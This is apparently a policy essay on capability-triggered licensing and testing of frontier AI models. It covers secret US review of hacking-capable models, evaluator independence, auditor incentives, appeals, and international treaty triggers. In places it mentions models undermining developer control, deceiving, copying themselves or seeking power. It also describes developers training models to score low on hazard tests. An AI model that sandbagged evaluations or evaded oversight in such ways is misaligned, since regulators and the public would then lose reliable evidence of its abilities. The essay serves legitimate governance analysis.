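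*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the leading American developers and would not apply to open-weight models. Models below the threshold aren't covered anyway, so the exemption matters only once an open-weight model is good enough at hacking to cross it. This undercuts one defense of the exemption, that open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. The exemption would also allow the release of such a model even though nobody could recall it afterward. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, as Barry estimates, they would reach the level of April's Mythos in about October or November 2026.

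A better argument for exempting open-weight models is that many of the strongest come from China, and their developers would ignore an American review. Reviewing only the American ones might move users to Chinese models. That is a reason to think the review can't control the spread of hacking ability for long, whichever models it covers.

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August presentation. A small company with a closed model can find out where the threshold is only by asking the government. An open-weight developer may be exempt, but it can hardly plan around an exemption known only from anonymous sources.

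In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order leaves its central term undefined. It warned that gaps would appear if major developers declined to take part or officials drew the criteria too narrowly, and suggested that Congress consider whether testing should be compulsory. The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The article also mentions that several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework.

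Secrecy also makes it impossible to judge how well the sorting works. The public knows of a few models that the government held back, but not their scores, the pass mark, or which models officials examined and let through. Without knowing which models passed, outsiders can't estimate how many dangerous ones the process misses. Anthropic's tests suggest that the evidence against Fable 5 was weak, but the company was disputing an order against its own product, so it isn't neutral. Fable 5's return could mean either that the government was wrong in June or that Anthropic fixed a real problem.

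### Is it licensing?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who co-wrote the proposal for a spending trigger, calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complains mainly that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Conner, whose employer often opposes Trump, also argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. Some people with no such connections agree.

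The administration calls the framework voluntary, and the text of the order supports that description. Axios' source denied that the administration was "suddenly taking a heavier hand" and said this was how it handled models of that caliber. OpenAI also described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

It helps to compare the two cases with the parts of a license.

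| Part of a license | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission comes first | No, Anthropic released both models without it | In practice yes, for a wide release |
| The authority can refuse | Yes, through export controls | It made a request, and OpenAI complied |
| The authority can attach conditions | Yes, access for selected American organizations came first | Yes, about 20 partners at first |
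| The authority can withdraw permission | It stopped access three days after release | Not tried |
| The permission belongs to the developer | No, Anthropic's other models stayed on sale | No, it concerned one family of models |

Anthropic's case looks most like a product recall, while OpenAI's looks like approval before sale, although OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. Neither company needed permission to train models or stay in business, so "de facto model approval" would be more accurate than "licensing", at least if that means licensing a developer.

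Conner and Ball are right that the label "voluntary" is misleading. OpenAI agreed to the limited release two weeks after the government took a competitor's models off the market. Two days before the preview, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models too. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had pointed out that companies could come to treat the order's arrangements as requirements. Wilson Sonsini adds that the president can demand information from companies about technology that affects national security, as the Biden administration did with AI developers.

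### Secrecy and speed

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train a model to fail it, and the answers could end up in training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened with ExploitBench. A realistic test might also use unpatched software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. Intelligence agencies may also not want to reveal which kinds of attack worry them most.

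These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions and answers, but not to the list of abilities that the government tests for, the deadline for its decisions or the exemption for open-weight models. The order reflects this distinction, since it describes the benchmarking process, but not the voluntary framework, as classified. The White House could publish most of the framework while keeping the tests secret.

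There is also a strong case for letting the executive act without waiting for Congress. An ordinary federal rule often takes more than a year, but OpenAI was testing a much more capable model by 7 August, six weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview. A staggered release also gives intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments can use the model. This was the administration's reasoning in OpenAI's case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The critics accept much of this. Ball says the security concerns are serious, and Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

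Their objections are mostly about how officials use the power. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly lets one political party's national committee use the best models before an election and keeps them from the other. A president could also delay one company's model and approve a rival's. The risk is plausible because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. No public evidence shows that either fact influenced the reviews, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had because the criteria were secret.

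Unpredictable reviews are also expensive. Ball says developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, Fable 5 lost about a fifth of it. Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that the government would refuse every request for a wide release until it had a safety standard. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days after that prediction and cleared GPT-5.6 a week later. Both companies got an answer within three weeks, but neither could have known when it would come or what would satisfy officials.

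Ball would rather regulate the companies, with private auditors checking whether each company follows its own safety plan. One reason is that future models may keep learning after release, so their weights may change daily or differ from user to user. The NSA might then approve a version that no longer exists by the time people use the model.

Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a statute could preserve most of the government's speed. For example, it could allow an immediate restriction of up to 30 days if the government gave the developer written reasons on the first day and presented any secret evidence to a judge in a closed hearing. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, within that limit. Anthropic would still have lost the sales, but it would have known from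 the start what the government wanted it to fix.

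## Who should run the tests that decide coverage?

Executive Order 14409 puts the director of the NSA in charge of setting the threshold and, on a common reading, of deciding which models meet it. A licensing law could divide the work differently. There are four jobs to assign:

- *Writing the test* means choosing the tasks, the tools that the model gets and the pass mark.
- *Running the test* means getting a particular model to do as well as it can.
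- *Checking the result* means reading the records, repeating some of the work and looking for signs that the testers didn't try hard enough.
- *Deciding coverage* means applying the law to the result and telling the developer whether it needs a license.

Different parties can write the test, run it, check the records, and decide whether a developer is covered. For example, a developer could run a test that an agency wrote, while an outside firm checked the records. Arguments over whether government or industry should test AI are usually about running the test. The first three jobs mostly take technical skill, but deciding coverage changes a company's legal position, so it should fall to officials whose decisions a court can review.

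Mistakes matter more in tests that decide coverage than in ordinary safety tests, because a developer that wrongly gets a low score goes unsupervised. Developers also have more reason to want a low score, since one point can save them the whole cost of a license.

Suppose a license costs a developer $20 million in security work and delay. The authority retests 10% of the models it has cleared, and a retest exposes a faked low score 80% of the time. A developer that faked a low score would then have an 8% chance of being caught, so the fine would have to exceed $250 million ($20 million / 0.08) to make cheating unprofitable. If the authority retested half of the cleared models, a fine above $50 million would be enough. Firm B, with its 40 staff, probably couldn't pay either fine. For small firms, the authority would have to retest nearly every cleared model or run the original test itself.

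### Developers testing themselves

Developers know their own models best and can test them at any point in training without revealing secrets to outsiders. California's SB 53 relies on this knowledge. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) says the law lets companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims, and adds that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

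A developer can get a low score without lying, by choosing an easy task or by giving up early on finding better tools. An outsider who sees only the final score can't detect this, but can check more if the developer also shares its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger of its models automating AI research. It published the review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report accordingly. METR was checking an argument, so it did not need to rerun every test.

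The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of a regulator handing some of its work to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. After an early safety analysis, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and key FAA engineers didn't know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020, a House committee found that some of the employees who acted for the FAA had known that a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator test, and had not told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

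Two lessons carry over to AI. Employees who certify their employer's product are under pressure even when they are honest, and a regulator that doesn't follow changes may approve something other than the final product. An AI model can change much more than an aircraft between testing and release. Self-testing would also be less reliable under a licensing law than it was in Boeing's case. Boeing was under FAA supervision throughout, the FAA had decades of agreed engineering standards, and the crashes exposed the error. A developer that cleared itself would have no supervisor, and the tests for dangerous capabilities are much less settled.

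Self-testing is still useful as a first screen. A developer could run inexpensive question sets by a fixed procedure and keep the records, as long as it couldn't clear itself when the score was close to the pass mark.

### Government testers

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require developers to submit their models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. Khan points out that the Center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the Center missed a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether the Center had enough staff to meet its deadlines. The Center would also develop its methods with the companies whose models it tests.

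A deadline is reasonable, since no company should have to wait indefinitely for an understaffed agency, but under OpenAI's plan the model goes on sale if the agency misses it. A licensing law could instead treat the developer as provisionally covered, which would let it keep working but require it to secure the model and report incidents. A slow agency would then cause unnecessary paperwork but would not leave dangerous models unsupervised.

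Governments have advantages in testing, including classified intelligence, weapons laboratories and secure computers. Khan argues that they could acquire the rest, including access to models, up-to-date methods and people with experience at AI companies. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government could test them all more quickly and independently than a new private industry could. This argument is weaker for a capability trigger, which is also meant to catch firms like Firm B, because someone has to screen the models of many small developers. Months after building its hardest cyber range, the British AI Security Institute had yet to run other companies' models on it.

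A testing body that is independent of industry may still face political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at the US Center, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If these officials decide which companies need a license, a president could pressure them to clear a friend's model or flag a critic's.

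The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to letting the NSA director both set the standard and make the final decision, because nobody outside the agency has the expertise to catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

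That would separate the person who writes the test from the people who check the result. But the centers would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already pays many of them. They would be good at finding technical mistakes but perhaps less good at resisting pressure from their sponsor. An assessor with a different sponsor, such as an Energy Department laboratory, would help.

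### Licensed private testers

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create a new kind of company called an independent verification organization (IVO). To get the required license from the Commerce Department, an IVO would have to submit its methods for approval and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose the license if, for example, new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not warned about the problem. As of late August, no committee had taken up the bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

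Each "very large" developer would have to hire an IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend work on the model.

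The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office makes clear that compute, revenue and spending would determine which companies are covered, not IVOs. An IVO would judge whether a covered company has reduced its risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them. That is a broader and vaguer question than whether a model can help a science graduate make a weapon. A licensing law could use the same organizations, but it would have to give them a narrower question and extend their work to firms far below the $5 billion revenue threshold.

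It might take years for enough IVOs to exist. Companies would not have to hire one until a year after the government had licensed an IVO with room for a client, so if none qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

The case for private testers is that they can adapt faster than an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Developers would join voluntarily and in return get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball includes safeguards to keep the bodies from competing by lowering their standards. Competition may well produce better tests, but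 voluntary participation can't work for a coverage test, because a developer that expected the test to show it needed a license could stay out.

Google, which has published its own blueprint for federal legislation, favors having an industry-backed body run the tests. Such a body could draw on the companies' engineers and money, and it would probably get started sooner than an agency. But if it also decided coverage, the large companies would in effect be ruling on which of their smaller rivals needed a license, and on whether they needed one themselves. An industry body could sensibly write draft tests for an agency to adopt. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would restrict private bodies more, letting private verifiers do some of the checking but giving them no part in setting or interpreting the rules.

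ARI's plan has three phases. At first the government examines every covered developer. Once officials certify that a field, such as biology, has enough private capacity, each developer also chooses an IVO to examine it. In the last phase the developer chooses one IVO and the government assigns another. The government always keeps a share of the examinations so that its staff remain able to repeat an IVO's work. ARI would let a private firm check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but it reserves for the government the judgment of whether the framework is good enough. Deciding coverage belongs with that judgment.

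### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Anthropic's June framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire whoever asks the least of them. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators, and says that highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned" to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. A good experiment on pollution audits suggests that random assignment works.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these rules for about half of its 473 factories, chosen at random. These factories were randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed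 fee, and engineers repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

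This is strong evidence that auditors skew their results in favor of clients who choose and pay them. But the researchers changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. An AI law that adopted only one of the changes might bring a much smaller improvement.

Some differences make the result harder to apply to AI:

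- Engineers can measure smoke again with a standard instrument and learn who was right. Nobody has an instrument that gives a model's true ability, so a second evaluator may simply disagree with the first.
- Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors. Only a few organizations can test for hazardous biology, and a random draw from three of them may pick one that has never worked with the developer's systems.
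- With hundreds of readings, researchers could see them bunch just below the limit. A licensing authority with a dozen large models a year would probably miss such a pattern.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the Zero Energy range cost about $50, so an authority with the range could afford to repeat the whole hacking test for any model. Repeating an eight-week laboratory trial would be much harder, even for only a tenth of all models.

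### Outsiders inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators know about a company's systems and what the company knows. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

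Embedded evaluators could help with timing. Because they work on site, they can test Firm C's model at each checkpoint without waiting for the company to send a finished one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also ask staff which tools made the model perform best, so they are less likely to conclude that a model is weak when they have only tested it poorly.

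OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, during which its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but considers the four organizations credible and their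 projects valuable.

These pilots mostly concern how models behave and how well companies monitor them, while a licensing trigger for biology or hacking would depend on what models are able to do. Embedded evaluators could be asked to test that too, but OpenAI's pilot won't show whether they can settle a dispute about a capability threshold.

The terms of access have improved quickly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. OpenAI has now agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR can disclose that Anthropic has removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used this right in its November assessment of research at Anthropic. The company had heavily redacted the assessment on the grounds that the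 details could help other AI developers move faster.

Readers of that report have to take METR's word for much of it. This would be less of a problem in a licensing system, because the evaluator could give the authority the full report and publish a redacted version. The FRONTIER Act does this for IVO reports and lets officials challenge redactions that go too far.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Those rules may be too strict for a field this small, where nearly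 everyone with the right skills knows someone at a leading company. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can end the arrangement can do so just before an unwelcome result.

The unsigned November 2026 proposal that contains the hazard scale would place federal examiners inside companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Because the examiners' access would come from the law, the company could not withdraw it. But examiners who spend years at one company may come to see things its way, which is why ARI wants both government and private teams to rotate. The drawback of rotation is that a new team needs months to learn a company's systems.

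No form of embedding would suit Firm B. Six outsiders would be a large presence in a firm of 40, and they would have little to do after the first few weeks.

### Dividing the work

| | Developer | Government body | Licensed private body | Outsiders inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Best on its own model | Best on weapons and classified threats | Varies, and the industry barely exists | High, but few people |
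| Access | Complete | Depends on the law | Broad under the FRONTIER Act | Broad, but the company can end it unless a law protects it |
| Independence | None | From industry more than from politics | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Weak if access depends on goodwill |
| Secrecy | Protects company secrets | Can use classified tests | Has to guard other companies' secrets | Keeps secrets on site |
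| Cost | Low for the public | Falls on taxpayers unless fees cover it | Falls on developers | High for each company |
| Speed | Days | Depends on staffing | Slow until enough firms have licenses | Fast once the team knows the systems |

No single arrangement works well in every respect, so it makes sense to split up the four jobs of writing the tests, running them, checking the results and deciding coverage. A government body could write the tests, with advice from companies and outside researchers, and keep the questions secret. Developers could run the cheap screening tests under a fixed procedure. If a model scored near or above the pass mark, an outside evaluator chosen by the licensing authority could run the expensive tests, on site at a large company or remotely for a small one. A different group, such as a national laboratory, could repeat a sample of the work, including tests of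 models that the screening had cleared. The licensing authority would then decide coverage and publish its reasons.

Dividing the work among several groups would be slower than letting an intelligence agency do everything, as the June order does on Wilson Sonsini's reading, but it would make one group's errors easier for another to find.

### What an evaluator's finding should do

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a bad test result. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government's evaluator could report a danger but could not stop the release. Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter unsafe models. The options it lists include fining a developer, forbidding it to release further models and, in extreme cases, restricting a model already in use.

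Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. One is to let it act only on specific violations, such as an unqualified evaluator, inadequate access for the evaluator, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the risk is significant. The agency could not rely on its own view of the risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would give the private evaluator a great deal of power. If a qualified evaluator with enough time wrongly found the risk to be low, the agency could do nothing. When tests decide coverage, an authority should be able to order a second test if it doubts the first, even if it can't overrule the first on its own.

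For a license trigger, the evaluator has to establish only what the model can do, which is less than either company's plan suggests. The license itself governs whether the developer may release the model, and it can take safeguards into account. Separating the capability finding from the release decision should make the evaluator's job easier, because finding that a model is above the threshold doesn't take the product off the market.

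### Paying for the tests

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have some interest in models staying on the market even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

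The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from tying an auditor's pay for its annual compliance audit to the results. But the developer can still hire someone else the next year, so auditors may worry about being replaced, as auditors in Gujarat did. ARI would send all examination fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from one developer. The cap can't be very low, because there are only a handful of large developers. At 25%, an IVO that did no other work would need at least four clients, out of perhaps five.

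Another problem with a capability trigger is that some of the firms to be tested are small. If Firm B had to pay $1 million for a proper biology test, it would have a good reason not to come forward. A levy on large developers could pay for every firm's tests. Forty such tests a year would cost $40 million, or $8 million each for five companies, which is under 1% of a $1 billion annual AI research budget. The large companies would complain, with some justification, that they were paying for their competitors' tests. But they would also benefit if testing kept a small firm's model from causing a disaster that led to much harsher rules.

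Lawsuits are another way to make evaluators careful. The FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from nearly all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. ARI would allow some protection while the government is testing the same models, but none once the public depends on the IVO's work. The public would clearly depend on a test that decides coverage, so ARI's approach would give the IVO no protection there. But full liability for a pandemic would bankrupt any evaluator and might leave nobody willing to do the work, so a fixed limit on damages for negligence seems a better compromise than immunity.

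### When evaluators disagree

In the earlier example, 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. If two evaluators test every model and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about roughly 11 models, and the law needs a rule for those cases.

| Rule | Dangerous models found, out of 5 | Harmless models flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
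| A flag from either evaluator is enough | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Both evaluators must flag the model | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| A third evaluator breaks ties | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Using a third evaluator to break ties looks attractive because it catches nearly as many dangerous models as the strictest rule and exempts almost all the harmless ones.

Some disagreements between testing teams shouldn't be settled by a vote. If one team gets a model to break into a well-defended network, that should be decisive even if two other teams fail, provided the authority confirms that the success was real and that the model hadn't seen the answers in training. A tie-breaker makes more sense when the data are noisy, such as when teams dispute whether a trial with 150 people shows a real improvement.

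Evaluators can also disagree about how to score the same runs. METR wrote that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs, so two honest teams with the same records could have put that model on different sides of a threshold. The authority can prevent many such disputes by setting the scoring rules before anyone sees the results. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

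The developer should be provisionally covered while a disagreement lasts. Under ARI's proposal, any marked difference between two examinations would lead to a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. That penalty should stay rare, because evaluators who feared it might start copying one another's results, which would make a second opinion worthless.

### Appeals

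A developer that disputes a finding should first be able to ask for a new test by a different evaluator. This is quicker than going to court, and judges are poorly qualified to decide whether a team of virologists used the right prompts. For disputes that continue, the FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders are a reasonable model. The developer can request a fast hearing, where the Commerce Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

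This model would need some changes to work for a license requirement. Coverage should not lapse after 90 days, because the AI system will still have the same abilities. At first, the government should have to show only reasonable grounds for suspicion, for the reasons that apply to any inconclusive test. If the test is classified, the developer will need someone with a security clearance to examine it on the developer's behalf. Otherwise, the developer would have to appeal its score without seeing the questions.

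A dangerous model that gets a low score is a harder problem because nobody appeals. The developer is happy, and the public doesn't know. Some other party therefore needs the right to reopen a clearance. The FRONTIER Act lets officials order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but only for very large developers. ARI would let a whistleblower's report start a new examination. That could help with Firm B, whose own biologists would probably be the first to notice that its model was more capable than its score indicated. A licensing law could extend both powers to cover any developer whose model has been tested.

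## Could states agree on a capability trigger in a treaty?

A national authority can order a second test if it doubts a developer's result, but a government that doubts a rival government's result can't do the same unless the two have agreed on it in advance. A treaty with a capability trigger would therefore need a way for each state to check what the others' developers have built. Most published proposals avoid this problem by mentioning capability but using compute to decide which developers the treaty covers.

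### What the proposals say about the trigger

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In their first statement (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023), the scientists recommended mandatory registration for creating, selling or using models "above a certain capability threshold", including open-source copies. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Hadfield, who had proposed her own registry three months earlier. The recommendation concerns national law and would require registration rather than a license. It doesn't specify the threshold or who would measure it.

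Five months later the group met in Beijing and broadened the trigger to "certain compute or capability thresholds". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists things that no AI system should do, such as copy itself without human approval, seek undue power, or substantially help someone design a weapon of mass destruction. Only some of these could serve as capability thresholds. A model may be able to seek power but never do so, and a capability test would not distinguish it from a model that does.

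IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice, comes closer to a usable trigger. It proposes "early-warning thresholds", capability levels that suggest a model may be near a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. This amounts to a permit for a single model, triggered by its capabilities, but the statement leaves the levels to be set later.

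*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give the main role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold, to which they could add other measures, and would test each model above it at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause the work. The treaty would therefore normally use compute to select models for testing, and the institutes' judgment of each model to decide whether its development could continue.

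Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals, whose compute thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold spread. So using compute makes the terms of an agreement clear, but it doesn't make it easy to agree on a number. In addition to a compute threshold, the campaign group PauseAI would cover models that their developers expect to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, but it concedes that this part may be hard to enforce.

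*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. National regulators would run a licensing system and allow a developer to deploy a model only with a valid safety case. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan recommends measuring training compute rather than the number of parameters because compute is easier to monitor. The plan also relies on regulators having "adequate independence" from politics. Other states would struggle to verify that independence in China and might now doubt it in the United States.

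### A draft treaty that chooses compute

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

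They write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. They also think numerical limits prevent arguments over what words mean. Their example is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

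Under the draft, the coalition's technical staff could still test the capabilities of models trained within the limits, to learn whether the limits should change. They could also pause a training run if monitoring showed worrying abilities.

With limits this low, a compute rule would no longer miss Firm B, which used 10^24 FLOP to adapt an open-weight model. That is ten times the cap on further training, so the treaty would forbid the adapted model even if no one had tested it. But the treaty would also forbid Firm A's harmless model and nearly everything else at the frontier. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Only someone who thinks, as they do, that the alternative carries a serious risk of extinction would find such a broad ban reasonable.

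The draft also has to ban research on better training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. States could leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after three years less than one H100 could do what takes 16 today (16 / 27 ≈ 0.6). A capability threshold would not go out of date in this way, but inspectors looking for hidden violations would have much less evidence to work with.

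### What one state can see of another's models

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s or their equivalent from the size of the buildings and the power they draw (roughly 14 megawatts). But nothing about a building shows whether the model inside is good at virology. Neither building size nor power draw would reveal Firm B's run, because it needed only about 1,000 chips for a month. The draft leaves clusters that small to each country's own police and regulators, with foreign inspectors watching.

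A state can learn a good deal about a rival's models once they are public. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like, while Chinese testers can at best use the leading American models through a paid service with the safeguards on. Neither side can test models that the other keeps inside a company or ministry, and those may be the strongest.

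Asking to see the other side's test results could also expose secrets, through either the tests or the scores. A good test of nuclear weapons knowledge would contain classified facts, and a good test of hazardous biology is partly a list of the steps where amateurs fail. A government that gave either test to a rival would reveal the knowledge the treaty was meant to protect. A hacking test would be easier to share, because two governments could jointly build a network for an imaginary company without revealing any real weakness. But the scores would be sensitive, since they would show each government how good the other's cyberattack tools might be.

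Governments may also disagree about which abilities are dangerous. In 2023, Altman suggested covering models that can change people's beliefs, which would appeal to a government that fears dissent but worry one that protects political speech. States also want some of these abilities for themselves, especially hacking. They should find it easier to agree on abilities that mostly help terrorists and criminals. The scientists' latest statement takes this approach. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that people with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and their call for states to treat this as a common threat.

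### Two states that test their own developers

Imagine State X and State Y agree to license any developer whose model scores 50 or more on a test of hazardous biology. Each has five developers, whose models would score 70, 60, 55, 45 and 30 under thorough testing, so each state should issue three licenses.

State X's institute doesn't test thoroughly. It lets developers see the questions beforehand, and the developers train their models to answer them badly, which lowers each model's score by 4 points. It also gives the models poor tools, which lowers each score by another 8. The scores fall to 58, 48, 43, 33 and 18, and only one developer needs a license. State Y sees the five low scores and can't tell whether State X's developers are behind or its testers are lax. State X's officials may not know either, if the institute tests poorly only because it lacks skilled staff.

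Both states have a reason to test loosely. Suppose each dangerous model that goes unlicensed gives its home state 4 points in sales and influence, but takes 3 points from each state in added risk. If only State X tests loosely, two of its models go unlicensed, and it gains 8 points and loses 6.

| | Y tests thoroughly | Y tests loosely |
|---|---|---|
| X tests thoroughly | X 0, Y 0 | X −6, Y +2 |
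| X tests loosely | X +2, Y −6 | X −4, Y −4 |

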